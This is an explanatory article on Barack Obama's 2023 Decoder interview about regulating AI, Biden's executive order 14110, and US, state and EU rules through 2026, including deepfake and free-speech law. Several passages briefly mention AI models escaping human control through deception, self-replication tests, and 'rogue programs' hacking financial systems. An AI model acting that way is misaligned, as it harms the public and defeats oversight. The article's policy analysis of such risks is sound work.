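# Barack Obama's 2023 Decoder interview on regulating AI

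## The interview and the executive order behind it

On 30 October 2023, Barack Obama, president of the United States from 2009 to 2017, talked with the journalist Nilay Patel about artificial intelligence (AI) and how a democracy should regulate it. Obama argued that AI will transform the economy, that governments should not try to stop it, and that it needs public rules that can change as the technology does. A few hours earlier, President Joe Biden, Obama's former vice president, had signed a long executive order on AI, and Obama treated it as the first part of those rules.

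Patel is editor-in-chief of The Verge, a technology news site, and hosts its podcast Decoder. He interviewed Obama at Obama's offices in Washington, and the episode came out on 7 November as The Verge's *Obama on AI, free speech, and the future of the internet* (2023). The video runs about 44 minutes. Two other podcasts, Pivot and Vox's policy show The Weeds, reran the conversation that month. In the introduction to the edited transcript (AIPressRoom's *Barack Obama on AI, free speech, and the future of the internet*), Patel says he wanted to talk to "Obama the constitutional law professor more than Obama the politician". Obama once taught constitutional law, and questions about speech and broadcasting law take up much of the middle of the episode.

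Obama wanted to reach Decoder's listeners, who follow technology closely and often work in it. He closed by directing them to ai.gov to look for government jobs. He appealed to both recent graduates and experienced coders who have "done fine, bought the house" and could spare a year or two for public work.

Obama began his argument with social media. He said that watching it transform public life in 2015 and 2016 taught him that a technology can do enormous good and still have unintended consequences. He expected AI to follow the same pattern with more force. He listed medical breakthroughs, individual tutoring for children in remote areas and help with greenhouse gases as possible benefits. His concerns included somebody in a basement making a new smallpox variant, hackers breaking into critical infrastructure, and AI entering children's lives in ways their parents never chose. He added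 that even the people who build large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) had recently seen faster progress than they expected.

From this he concluded that government has to know what is going on, and that companies building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have to be open about them. He thought rules should cover the risks people can already foresee and leave room for innovation. He thought Biden's order mattered as "the beginning of building out a framework".

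### What Biden ordered

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can give them tasks and deadlines and direct how they use their existing powers. It cannot spend money that Congress has not approved, and it can put duties on private companies only where an existing law allows it. The closing provisions of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) require agencies to act "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations" and give nobody a right to sue. Independent regulators fall outside the order's definition of an agency, so Biden could only encourage bodies such as the Federal Communications Commission to consider acting. A successor can cancel an order with a signature, as President Trump did with this one on 20 January 2025, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

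Most of the order therefore assigns tasks to the government itself. The legal database AGORA, in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, classifies it as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector. Fortune (2023) reported that an official told reporters the day before the signing that agencies would complete their tasks over 90 to 365 days, with the safety items due first. The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023) described the order as America's first concerted attempt to control how people use AI, limited mainly by the lack of comprehensive federal law to support it.

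The big exception is a reporting duty for the developers of large models. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), works across many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

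Nobody can apply that definition with confidence to a model that does not exist yet, so the order adds a stand-in that a company can calculate in advance. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second and whose machines shared a fast enough network. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

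A company over the line had to tell the government about

- its current and planned training work, and how it protected that work from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy and run it, and how the company guarded them;
- how the model did in red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or do harm. The order gave the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology 270 days to write guidelines for red teaming. Until then, companies had to report any red-team tests they had already run for certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

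This is narrower than Patel's description in The Verge's recording, where he says the order "mandates" red teaming, transparency and watermarking. He is roughly right about transparency, though the reports went to the government and not to the public. He is half right about red teaming, because the reporting section requires companies to hand over test results but does not clearly require them to run the tests. It also gives officials no power to block a model that does badly.

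The summary is wrong about watermarking, at least for companies. The order defined watermarking as embedding information in AI output that is hard to remove and that lets people or software check where the output came from. Commerce had 240 days to report on the available methods and another 180 to issue guidance. The White House budget office then had 180 more to tell agencies how to label *their own* content. That last step could have come as late as June 2025, when the order was no longer in force. The closest the order came to regulating private firms' labels was an instruction to the council that writes federal purchasing rules to *consider* changing them. Later in the episode, Patel asked Obama to defend a government that would "tell Adobe" to put a label on an edited picture. The order contained no such command, but Obama did not point this out and discussed the free-speech problem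 as if it did.

Patel also spoke of "regulating biosynthesis", and here again the order used a softer tool. Obama's man in a basement would need physical genetic material as well as instructions, and specialist companies make such material to order. The White House science office had 180 days to set up a framework encouraging those companies to screen customers' requests. Agencies that fund life-science research then had another 180 days to make buying from suppliers who follow the framework a condition of funding. This gives the agencies real leverage over universities, but it does much less about a buyer with private funds and a supplier who ignores the framework, which is closer to the case Obama was worried about. Biden also ordered a study of how AI could raise or lower biological risks, and an assessment, with recommendations, of which kinds of model might help someone make weapons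 of mass destruction.

Obama seemed to like the hiring provisions best. He described them as a call for "hotshot young people" to do a stint in government. In the order itself, they are mostly personnel administration: a task force to speed up and track the recruitment of AI specialists, a review of whether agencies could hire them directly without the usual competition, and plans for fast recruitment through existing programmes. These included the US Digital Service, which Obama's administration had set up to bring technologists into government for limited terms.

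### Obama's part in the order

Obama had been involved in the work on the order he praised in the interview. On 3 November, four days after the recording and four days before the release, NBC News reported in *Biden quietly tapped Obama to help shape his AI strategy* that he had been advising the White House on AI for five months at Biden's request. The two men had discussed the subject by phone in June and again over lunch. Obama then kept in touch with Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, and two other senior aides. Obama's and Biden's teams were in contact about a dozen times, including while officials were finalising the order. Aides also credited Obama with helping to lay the groundwork for technology companies to agree voluntarily to have their models tested before release. The Washington Examiner, in *Barack Obama has been working for months to shape the White House's AI approach*,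 counted 15 companies that signed agreements with the White House.

ABC News went a little further the same day, reporting in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) that Obama "helped draft" the policy and had met congressional leaders, including Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, about regulation. Zients told ABC on the record that Obama's advice had been "critical".

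Nearly all of this comes from aides to the two men, who had good reason to make the collaboration sound important, and neither outlet identified a provision that Obama wrote or changed. The reports are good evidence that he took part, but they only weakly support any claim about how much difference he made.

Listeners learned much less about Obama's role in the order. Patel says in his introduction that they will hear Obama say "he's been talking to the Biden administration" and to technology leaders about regulation. Obama does not mention his contact with the administration until almost 39 minutes in, when he recalls having stressed "in conversations with them" that the order was only a start. Elsewhere he sounds like an interested observer who "was glad to see" what the administration had done. Neither man mentions Biden's request, the five months, or the exchanges during the final drafting.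 In his written statement on the order, which appears in Santa Cruz Works' *Obama on Biden's Executive Order*, Obama applauds the administration and urges Congress to fund the work but does not mention his own role in it.

It is unsurprising that a former president talks to his old vice president's staff, but Obama worked on the order, so his description of it as "so important" deserves about as much weight as any contributor's opinion of the finished product. His account of the order's purpose deserves more, since he was close enough to know it. The same is true of his reports of what technology executives told him, because he had been meeting some of them to win them over to the White House's approach.

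Obama defends the order most clearly when he imagines critics asking "Where's the teeth in this?" and answers that rules will unfold over the next two to five years. He is an interested party, but the defence is fair, because an executive order could not have had much more enforcement power without Congress. He also seems to have stayed interested in regulation after calling the order "just the start". The Obama Foundation's *President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead* reports that he later told members of its leadership programme he had "not yet seen" an effective regulatory framework.

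### The 2016 White House report

Obama also has a longer record on AI, which he brought up almost at once. He told Patel that in his last year in office he had "my science guy, John Holdren", and former White House chief of staff John Podesta gather experts for a big report on AI. He may have combined two projects in his memory. Holdren and Megan Smith, the government's chief technology officer, signed the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Podesta had worked on an earlier White House review of big data, which the AI report builds on.

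The council coordinates science policy across the government. Its report came after the White House science office co-hosted five public workshops and received 161 responses to a request for comments. The council was cautious about regulation. It said that if AI went into an already regulated product, such as a car or a drone, officials should first ask whether the existing rules covered the new risk and adapt them if they did not. Most commenters thought broad regulation of AI was inadvisable at that time. But the council insisted that agencies needed their own senior technical experts, and it recommended exchange programs to bring them in. It expected automation to affect lower-wage jobs most.

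Obama fairly summed up the mood of 2016 as a feeling that "we may be overhyping how quick it's going to come". Holdren and Smith thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match human intelligence across the board within 20 years, or by 2036. The council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that "General AI", a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away. But it also cited a survey of AI researchers in which half put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50 percent or more, which is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" by 2036.

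The council also concluded that fears of superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that, whether or not the fears were justified, the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, and pay for research on the longer-term ones. This reasoning holds as long as the same policies suit both cases, but by 2023 the policies had started to differ. A duty to report the security of model weights, or tests for self-replication, makes sense mainly if one expects models to become dangerous in themselves, and would have been out of place in a plan for self-driving cars.

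Readers at the time disagreed about the White House report's tone. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, called the result "very promising" because the government had acknowledged the long-term risk and recommended research on it. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) mocked a passage that likened the promise of AI to that of mobile computing, and suspected that the officials knew better but did not want to alarm the public. Seven years later, Obama repeated an unnamed technology executive's comparison of AI to electricity.

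Obama keeps much of the 2016 approach in the interview. He still begins with existing law, which he thinks may be enough for AI in medicine, and he still wants experts inside government. But he now adds that for some systems "an existing agency, an existing law, just doesn't work", and his example is large language models that their own developers do not fully understand. The council had anticipated part of this problem in 2016, when university researchers and companies still published most of their basic AI research. It warned that if competition made the companies more secretive, the government would find it harder to track progress.

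## Safety rules for the most powerful AI models

Obama argues for regulating frontier models from premises that much of the AI industry already accepted in 2023. He begins with the size of AI's benefits and dangers, and his argument depends on both. If AI offered only dangers, such as a new smallpox variant, a ban would be the obvious answer. Because he also expects medical breakthroughs, he says in The Verge's recording that he does not want to "put the genie back in the bottle".

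Obama's next premise is that models may do things nobody asked for, a different risk from people misusing an obedient model to cause harm, as in the smallpox and hacked infrastructure examples. When Patel remarked that computers would do what people told them to, Obama cut in, "We hope they do what we think we're telling them to do." His remark plainly describes the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend. He later used the term when discussing large language models whose developers "aren't entirely confident" about what the models are doing.

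Understanding a model and making it behave well are separate problems. A developer might not understand a model that behaves well, or might know why a model misbehaves and still be unable to fix it. The problems are connected in practice because a developer who does not understand how a model works has to judge it by its behaviour in tests, and good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how the model will behave in situations the tests did not cover.

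Obama's third premise is that AI companies' safety protocols and tests "may not be where they need to be yet", which he says the companies themselves acknowledge. He therefore wants government to "plant a flag" and says frontier companies should disclose their safety protocols and tests, with "some independent verification" that the protocols work. The framework must also be able to change, because the models change so quickly. His example of what could go wrong was "rogue programs" hacking into the financial system. That sounded speculative in 2023, but by September 2026 leading AI companies had disclosed real hacking incidents involving their models. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Robin Jia, a computer scientist, as saying that the consequences "are only going to get greater" as models improve.

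Obama's proposal is modest. He does not say who should check the models or what should happen to one that fails. An audit by a firm the developer hires is much weaker than a government inspection, and neither achieves much if the developer can still release a model that fails. The bills before Congress in December 2026 differ mostly on these points.

Both men wanted to avoid repeating what happened with social media. Patel said the country had "basically failed to regulate social networks" and asked what Obama would take from that failure. Obama's answer was mainly about timing. He said Biden's order mattered because it began building a framework before anyone knew all the problems. But he did not explain why regulation had failed the first time, and starting early helps only if the problem was a late start. If the problem was that Congress could not agree on a law, AI regulation would face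 the same obstacle. The record so far fits the second explanation better. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Flexible rules also need people who can tell when to change them, which is why Obama appealed to engineers. He wanted people who understand the models to work in government, universities and nonprofits as well as in companies, so that AI is not "just being driven by a few people". Patel fairly pointed out a split between the ordinary people Obama wanted to hear from and the engineers who would write the rules. But officials without expertise have to rely on the companies to explain the technology, which is one way an industry ends up writing its own rules.

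### Regulatory capture

Patel asked whether the companies calling for regulation were "just incumbents wanting to cement their position". Economists call this danger regulatory capture, in which rules meant to restrain established companies end up benefiting them.

Prominent AI researchers made the same charge that week. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI and were stoking fear of human extinction to get damaging laws passed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying on a massive scale, and warned that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta was giving away its models' weights, but regulation can in fact favor large companies. Lawyers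 and auditors cost a small company a much larger share of its income than they cost Google. A developer who publishes a model's weights also cannot control what people later do with them, so a rule that held developers responsible for misuse could end open release.

Obama agreed that people were "rightly" suspicious, but said the technology leaders he had met showed "genuine humility" for the first time because they had seen what the models might do. He also thought they had a selfish reason to want rules. If AI is as big as electricity, one disaster or an "unfettered race to the bottom" could ruin a profitable business for everybody.

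This explains why an executive might sincerely want regulation, but it does not answer the objection. A company can fear a disaster and still prefer the rules that hurt its rivals most. Obama would have done better to point to the design of the rules. Biden's reporting duty started at an amount of computing that only very rich developers could afford, and it required them to report information but not to seek permission. The original FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, also scaled its duties to the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Licences and liability are harder to defend this way, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

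Later events give some support to Obama's reading of the executives. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the development of more capable models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk publicly backed the proposal, according to Gil (2026), in *Barack Obama*. A company gives something up by slowing down, so the executives' support is harder to explain if fear of AI is only a lobbying tool. However, a slowdown that every company observed would also protect whichever one is ahead.

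### Airbags and the cost of caution

Patel also asked Obama about the Silicon Valley view that any constraint on technology is bad. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had stated it in its strongest form two weeks earlier in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argued that slowing AI will cause preventable deaths, which he called a form of murder. The argument deserves an answer from anyone who expects medical breakthroughs from AI, as Obama does. Unlike the victims of a disaster, patients who die because a slower industry has not yet found a drug cannot be identified.

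Obama conceded that "you can over-regulate", but said that basic safety standards "actually create marketplaces and are good for business". He gave food and electric sockets as examples. Shoppers cannot see salmonella, so food rules let them buy from strangers without fear. Sockets mostly need to be the same everywhere and not shock people, and in the United States a private association writes the model electrical code that states and cities adopt. The socket example is therefore better evidence for shared standards than for regulators.

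Airbags are Obama's best example because the industry did resist them. He recalled people warning that "you're gonna kill the automobile", but said manufacturers then worked out how to fit airbags, costs fell and everybody was better off.

The US Department of Transportation proposed requiring automatic crash protection, which in practice meant airbags or self-fastening belts, in 1969. Carmakers fought the idea for years, and the Supreme Court compared their campaign to a war when it ruled against the Reagan administration's withdrawal of the requirement in 1983. Congress finally passed an airbag mandate in 1991, and it covered all new cars from the 1998 model year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017.

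The same agency attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags going off in low-speed crashes, and many of the dead were children. Early airbags inflated with great force partly because the official test required them to protect an adult man not wearing a seat belt. In 1997 the agency let manufacturers use weaker airbags, and in 2000 it ordered tests with dummies the size of small women and children.

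The mandate saved far more people than it killed, and the industry did not collapse. The case also supports Obama's demand for flexibility, since regulators had to correct a rule that was doing harm. It applies less well to AI in three respects.

- Crash investigators could count deaths and trace them to a cause. Nobody has an equally good test for whether a model will help someone make a weapon, and Obama's own premise is that the existing tests may fall short.
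- It took 22 years to get from the first proposal to the statute. AI developers replace their best models within months.
- Airbags failed one car at a time, which left regulators room to learn from the failures. A smallpox outbreak might not.

The last difference strengthens the case for acting before the first disaster, but it also means acting with worse evidence than the airbag regulators had. Much depends on how expensive the rule is. Disclosure and a short period of testing cost little compared with redesigning every car in the country. Even Trump, in his executive order of June 2026, asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Andreessen is right that a month's delay has drawbacks. People who think there is even a small chance of catastrophe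 will probably accept them, unlike those who think the danger is imaginary.

### Three years after "just the start"

Obama's answer to critics who found the order toothless, that rules would unfold over two to five years, gives him until late 2028.

In a collection of assessments by Brookings (2024), Courtney Radsch wrote that, by the administration's own count, agencies completed all 150 of the order's requirements in the first year. A new AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department signed agreements with leading companies to red-team their models. But Radsch thought the order did little about the market power of a few technology giants, and Nicol Turner Lee warned in the same collection that it needed legislation to survive partisan politics.

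Turner Lee was right. Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after it was issued. Republicans had called it dangerous in their platform, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI, and the new White House said its burdens on companies threatened American leadership. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule for the reports on large models but never finished it. Obama had asked for a framework that could adapt, and an executive order is easy to change, but that also makes it easy for the next president to abolish. Car safety regulation is more durable because a statute keeps the regulator in existence, while the regulator can still revise the technical standards.

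On Decoder, Obama had presented the US Digital Service as a model of public service. Trump turned it into the US DOGE Service, the base for Elon Musk's cost-cutting campaign, and 21 of its staff resigned together in protest in February 2025. The AI Safety Institute survived under new names and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about its independence. Its independence matters for Obama's plan because the centre is the obvious federal body to do the verifying.

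The first binding rules came from US states and the European Union. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large frontier developers, defined by the same computing threshold as Biden's order, to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law requires the disclosure Obama asked for, but it does not require an independent audit. New York passed its own law in December. The European Union went further. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

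The Trump administration has moved back towards testing AI models, but without a law. The June order does not let the government approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it in September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers. This is nearly the opposite of what Obama wanted, because the public cannot check either the companies or those testing their models.

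On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. As Rugaber and colleagues point out, the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under Obama, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Ng and LeCun had feared heavy rules that shut out rivals, whereas the risk with this accord is light rules whose reach the biggest companies decide.

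The accord now at least has a timetable. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, and they set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills now before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

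| Measure | Who checks the models | What else it does |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | An auditor the company hires | Creates no legal penalty |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Requires approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards, makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

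All three bills go beyond what Obama described in 2023, because a failed check could stop a model's release. The SAFE AI Act is the most flexible because it lets officials set and revise the limits. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. It is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, though only one Republican has backed it. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

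Obama was right that rules would keep developing after 2023, and his forecast has almost two years left to run. But he was too confident that American regulation would grow out of Biden's order step by step. Trump cancelled the order, states and the European Union wrote the first binding rules, and the federal government returned to the subject mainly through promises from companies.

### Obama's position in 2026

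In September 2026, at an event with Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, Obama said Democrats should campaign on AI with a plan for safety, a plan to protect children and "very concrete" thinking about lost jobs, according to Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). The News International's *Obama urges democrats to build AI plan before it’s too late* (2026), citing the New York Times, adds that he told donors at a private fundraiser that companies' rapid development of AI "can be dangerous" without stronger oversight.

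On 14 September, Obama posted a statement calling the frontier companies' agreement on the need to slow down a "good and necessary first step". He wrote that he was neither an "AI accelerationist" nor a "doomer", and that the industry should not make the important choices alone. He asked Washington for "concrete proposals, laws and regulations" on safety, jobs and children. He also promoted Project Blueprint, which aims to bring AI leaders and Democratic lawmakers together on policy. The venture capital firm SV Angel set up the project, which may trouble people worried about regulatory capture.

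Obama's attitude to speed has changed most since 2023. He told Patel that good rules need not slow innovation and may accelerate it, but in 2026 he called a slowdown necessary. His emphasis has also moved from an executive order that begins a conversation to laws, and from praise for executives' humility to warnings about private control. He still expects breakthroughs in medicine, energy and education, fears catastrophe, and wants government to balance the benefits against the risks. Kamala Harris, Biden's vice president, was more specific on the same day, calling for a "federal entity" to oversee AI and test it independently.

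Trump takes the opposite view. Asked that month whether AI worried him, he said his concern was that the United States might not win the race to develop it, and he later called fears about the technology a "hoax". His best argument is that if America slows down alone, it may hand the lead to China. As he put it in Fortune's report, "whoever wins AI wins". He has not been consistent. Two weeks after the "hoax" posts, he signed an accord stating that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. But his inconsistency does not weaken the argument about China, and domestic rules alone would not resolve that concern.

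Obama told Patel in 2023 that AI would need "cross-border frameworks", and he welcomed the safety summit that Britain was holding that week. The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration, which recognised serious risks from frontier models but was not binding. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. That could help in an emergency, but it sets no common standard for testing or releasing models. Trump made clear within days that he wanted to go little further, saying "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

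## Free speech, deepfakes and the duties of platforms

The safety rules Obama wanted mostly concern what an AI model can do. Rules about the pictures, voices and words people make with it face a further obstacle in the First Amendment, which stops the US government, but not private companies, from restricting speech. Patel spent about eleven minutes of the interview on the First Amendment.

### Deepfakes and labels

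A deepfake is realistic audio, image or video of a real person, made or altered with AI. Patel called Obama one of the most deepfaked people in the world, then used Photoshop, Adobe's picture editor, to describe the legal problem with a labelling rule. One edit to a picture would need no label, but a slightly different edit would prompt the government to intervene with Adobe. The obvious way to decide which edits count is by what the finished picture shows, and American courts are especially suspicious of laws that do this.

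Obama did not think anyone could write a "blanket rule". He expected rules to develop case by case, as they had for earlier media, and compared a deepfake of himself with one of a 13-year-old girl. The law strongly protects people who make fun of public figures like him, but the girl is a private citizen, so "we're gonna treat that differently". He also distinguished political commentary and satire from cyberbullying.

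Supreme Court precedent supports Obama on satire. In 1988 the Court threw out the damages that the preacher Jerry Falwell had won from Hustler magazine over a crude parody, partly because readers could not reasonably have taken it as fact. But the fakes Obama compares differ in both whom they depict and their purpose, and Congress has since adopted a different dividing line.

The federal Take It Down Act covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones. According to IAPP's *Take It Down Act*, a guide for privacy professionals, the criminal ban took effect when President Trump signed the law on 19 May 2025, and the duties on platforms followed a year later. The Act protects famous adults as well as schoolgirls, although its ban on fakes of adults exempts matters of public concern. What the image shows matters more than how well known the person is. A sexual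 fake of Obama would probably break the law, but a fake of a schoolgirl shouting racist abuse would not, however cruel it was.

A platform has 48 hours from a valid request to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). This resembles copyright law, which Patel called "the most effective speech regulation on the internet" because everyone accepts that Disney can demand the removal of what it owns. Obama attributed that to property and money. The Act gives a similar power to people with no property claim. Unlike copyright law, it neither lets the person who posted the material contest a demand nor penalises people who knowingly lie in one, so a cautious platform has good reason to delete lawful pictures too.

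A realistic fake of a candidate, posted the night before an election, is a much harder case for Obama. Its target is a public figure and its subject is politics, which both favour protecting it. But the maker is not joking, and the fake works only on people who believe it. The candidate might win a defamation suit by proving that the maker knew the recording was false, but the verdict would come long after the vote.

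California passed two laws against election deepfakes in September 2024. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, Governor Gavin Newsom had recently denounced a video by Christopher Kohls in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". The institute represents Kohls, who had labelled the video a parody.

The first law, AB 2839, applied to people who distribute "materially deceptive" election content. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held it unconstitutional in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and mentioned the robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary that imitated Biden's voice and urged people not to vote. But the law discriminated by viewpoint, because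 it punished fakes likely to harm a candidate and ignored fakes that would help one. It also let anyone who received a fake sue over it. It exempted satire only if the maker added a label, which would have filled the screen in many videos and, Mendez thought, would "kill the joke". At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered Kohls's video.

Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive. California could ban provable lies about when, where or how to vote, or false speech that actually intimidates voters, or it could allow only candidates harmed by a fake to sue. A ban on lies about voting might cover something like the New Hampshire calls, but it would not cover a fake video of a candidate confessing to bribery. For such a video, Mendez relied mainly on existing law, fact-checking and counter-speech, including the crowdsourced notes on X. These remedies take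 time, which is scarce the night before an election.

The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block some election deepfakes and label others, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Mendez struck it down on a different ground, as the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) reported. He found that it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post. California has appealed, and both sides filed briefs in January and March 2026. For now, Mendez's order on AB 2839 protects only Kohls and the two other plaintiffs.

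Montana lost a similar case in September 2026, over images much less dramatic than a faked confession. A political committee had added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates for its flyers, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Photoshop has made such edits possible for decades. Montana's law required disclaimers on *negative* political ads with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), so it had the same viewpoint problem as California's. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reported that Judge Susan Watters stopped officials from enforcing the law against the committee and its treasurer, which let them run the AI-made ads they planned for the general election.

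Patel also asked whether the rules should bind individuals, toolmakers such as Adobe or distributors such as Facebook. Obama said only that "we're gonna have to sort out" who is responsible. California's two failed laws targeted individuals and distributors. Another California law, the AI Transparency Act of 2024, targets toolmakers. It requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden mark of origin in the images, video and audio those systems make. This law comes closest to solving Patel's Photoshop problem, because the duty depends on the tool, whatever the picture shows. But a forger can use software that adds no mark, and a hidden mark helps voters only if a platform reads it and tells them.

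Obama was right that a broad rule would fail and that the law would develop through cases. But his distinction between public figures and private citizens does not help with election deepfakes, whose victims include both the public figure and the voters.

### "Close to a First Amendment absolutist"

Obama calls himself "close to a First Amendment absolutist". He says government should generally not regulate speech, even when it is offensive or mean, and he is "even game to argue" that social media platforms should also start from free speech. But he adds that "we've never had completely free speech", citing laws against child pornography, human trafficking, and speech "really harmful to the public health and welfare". He says courts evaluate these laws by coming up with "time, place, manner restrictions".

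Obama conflates two doctrines. A time, place or manner rule applies regardless of what people say. A town can ban loudspeakers at midnight if the ban covers every message, serves a significant interest without restricting much more speech than necessary, and leaves people other good ways to be heard. The ban on child sexual abuse material depends entirely on content and applies always and everywhere. The Supreme Court allows content bans like this only in a few narrow categories, including incitement, true threats, fraud and defamation. Human trafficking is mostly conduct, so laws against it are hardly an exception to free speech.

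A rule about deepfakes of candidates depends on what the videos show, so a state cannot defend it as a time, place or manner rule. The rule has to fit one of the narrow categories or pass strict scrutiny, the test California failed. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling purpose and the least restrictive means of achieving it.

The First Amendment also has no general exception for speech that harms the public welfare. In 2010, in a case about videos of animal cruelty, the Supreme Court refused to create new exceptions by weighing the value of speech against its harm to society. Two years later it protected a man who had lied about receiving the Medal of Honor. The government therefore cannot punish most false claims about vaccines, though listeners could take Obama's phrase to mean that it can.

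He also mentioned Skokie, an Illinois village where many Holocaust survivors lived and where a Nazi group wanted to march in the 1970s. The courts eventually sided with the Nazis. Obama called the case "a tough one", though a free speech absolutist would not find it tough.

In November 2023, the law professor Jonathan Turley attacked Obama's description of himself as close to a First Amendment absolutist in *Absolute Nonsense*. Turley mainly argues that because the First Amendment binds only the state, a person can be nearly absolutist about it and still be happy for private companies to remove a great deal of speech, with officials encouraging them. He calls this "censorship by surrogate" and cites a 2023 injunction by Judge Terry Doughty against the Biden administration's dealings with social media companies. He adds that Obama once compared corporate censors to meat inspectors.

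Obama made the comparison in a speech at Stanford University on 21 April 2022, to more than 600 people in the hall and over 250,000 online, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Barack Obama Addresses the Intersection of Online Disinformation, Regulation and Democracy*. Turley reverses it. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2022), Obama says a company with a secret technique for keeping hot dogs fresh need not reveal it to the world, but does "have to tell the meat inspector". The meat company represents a platform, and the inspector represents a regulator examining its methods.

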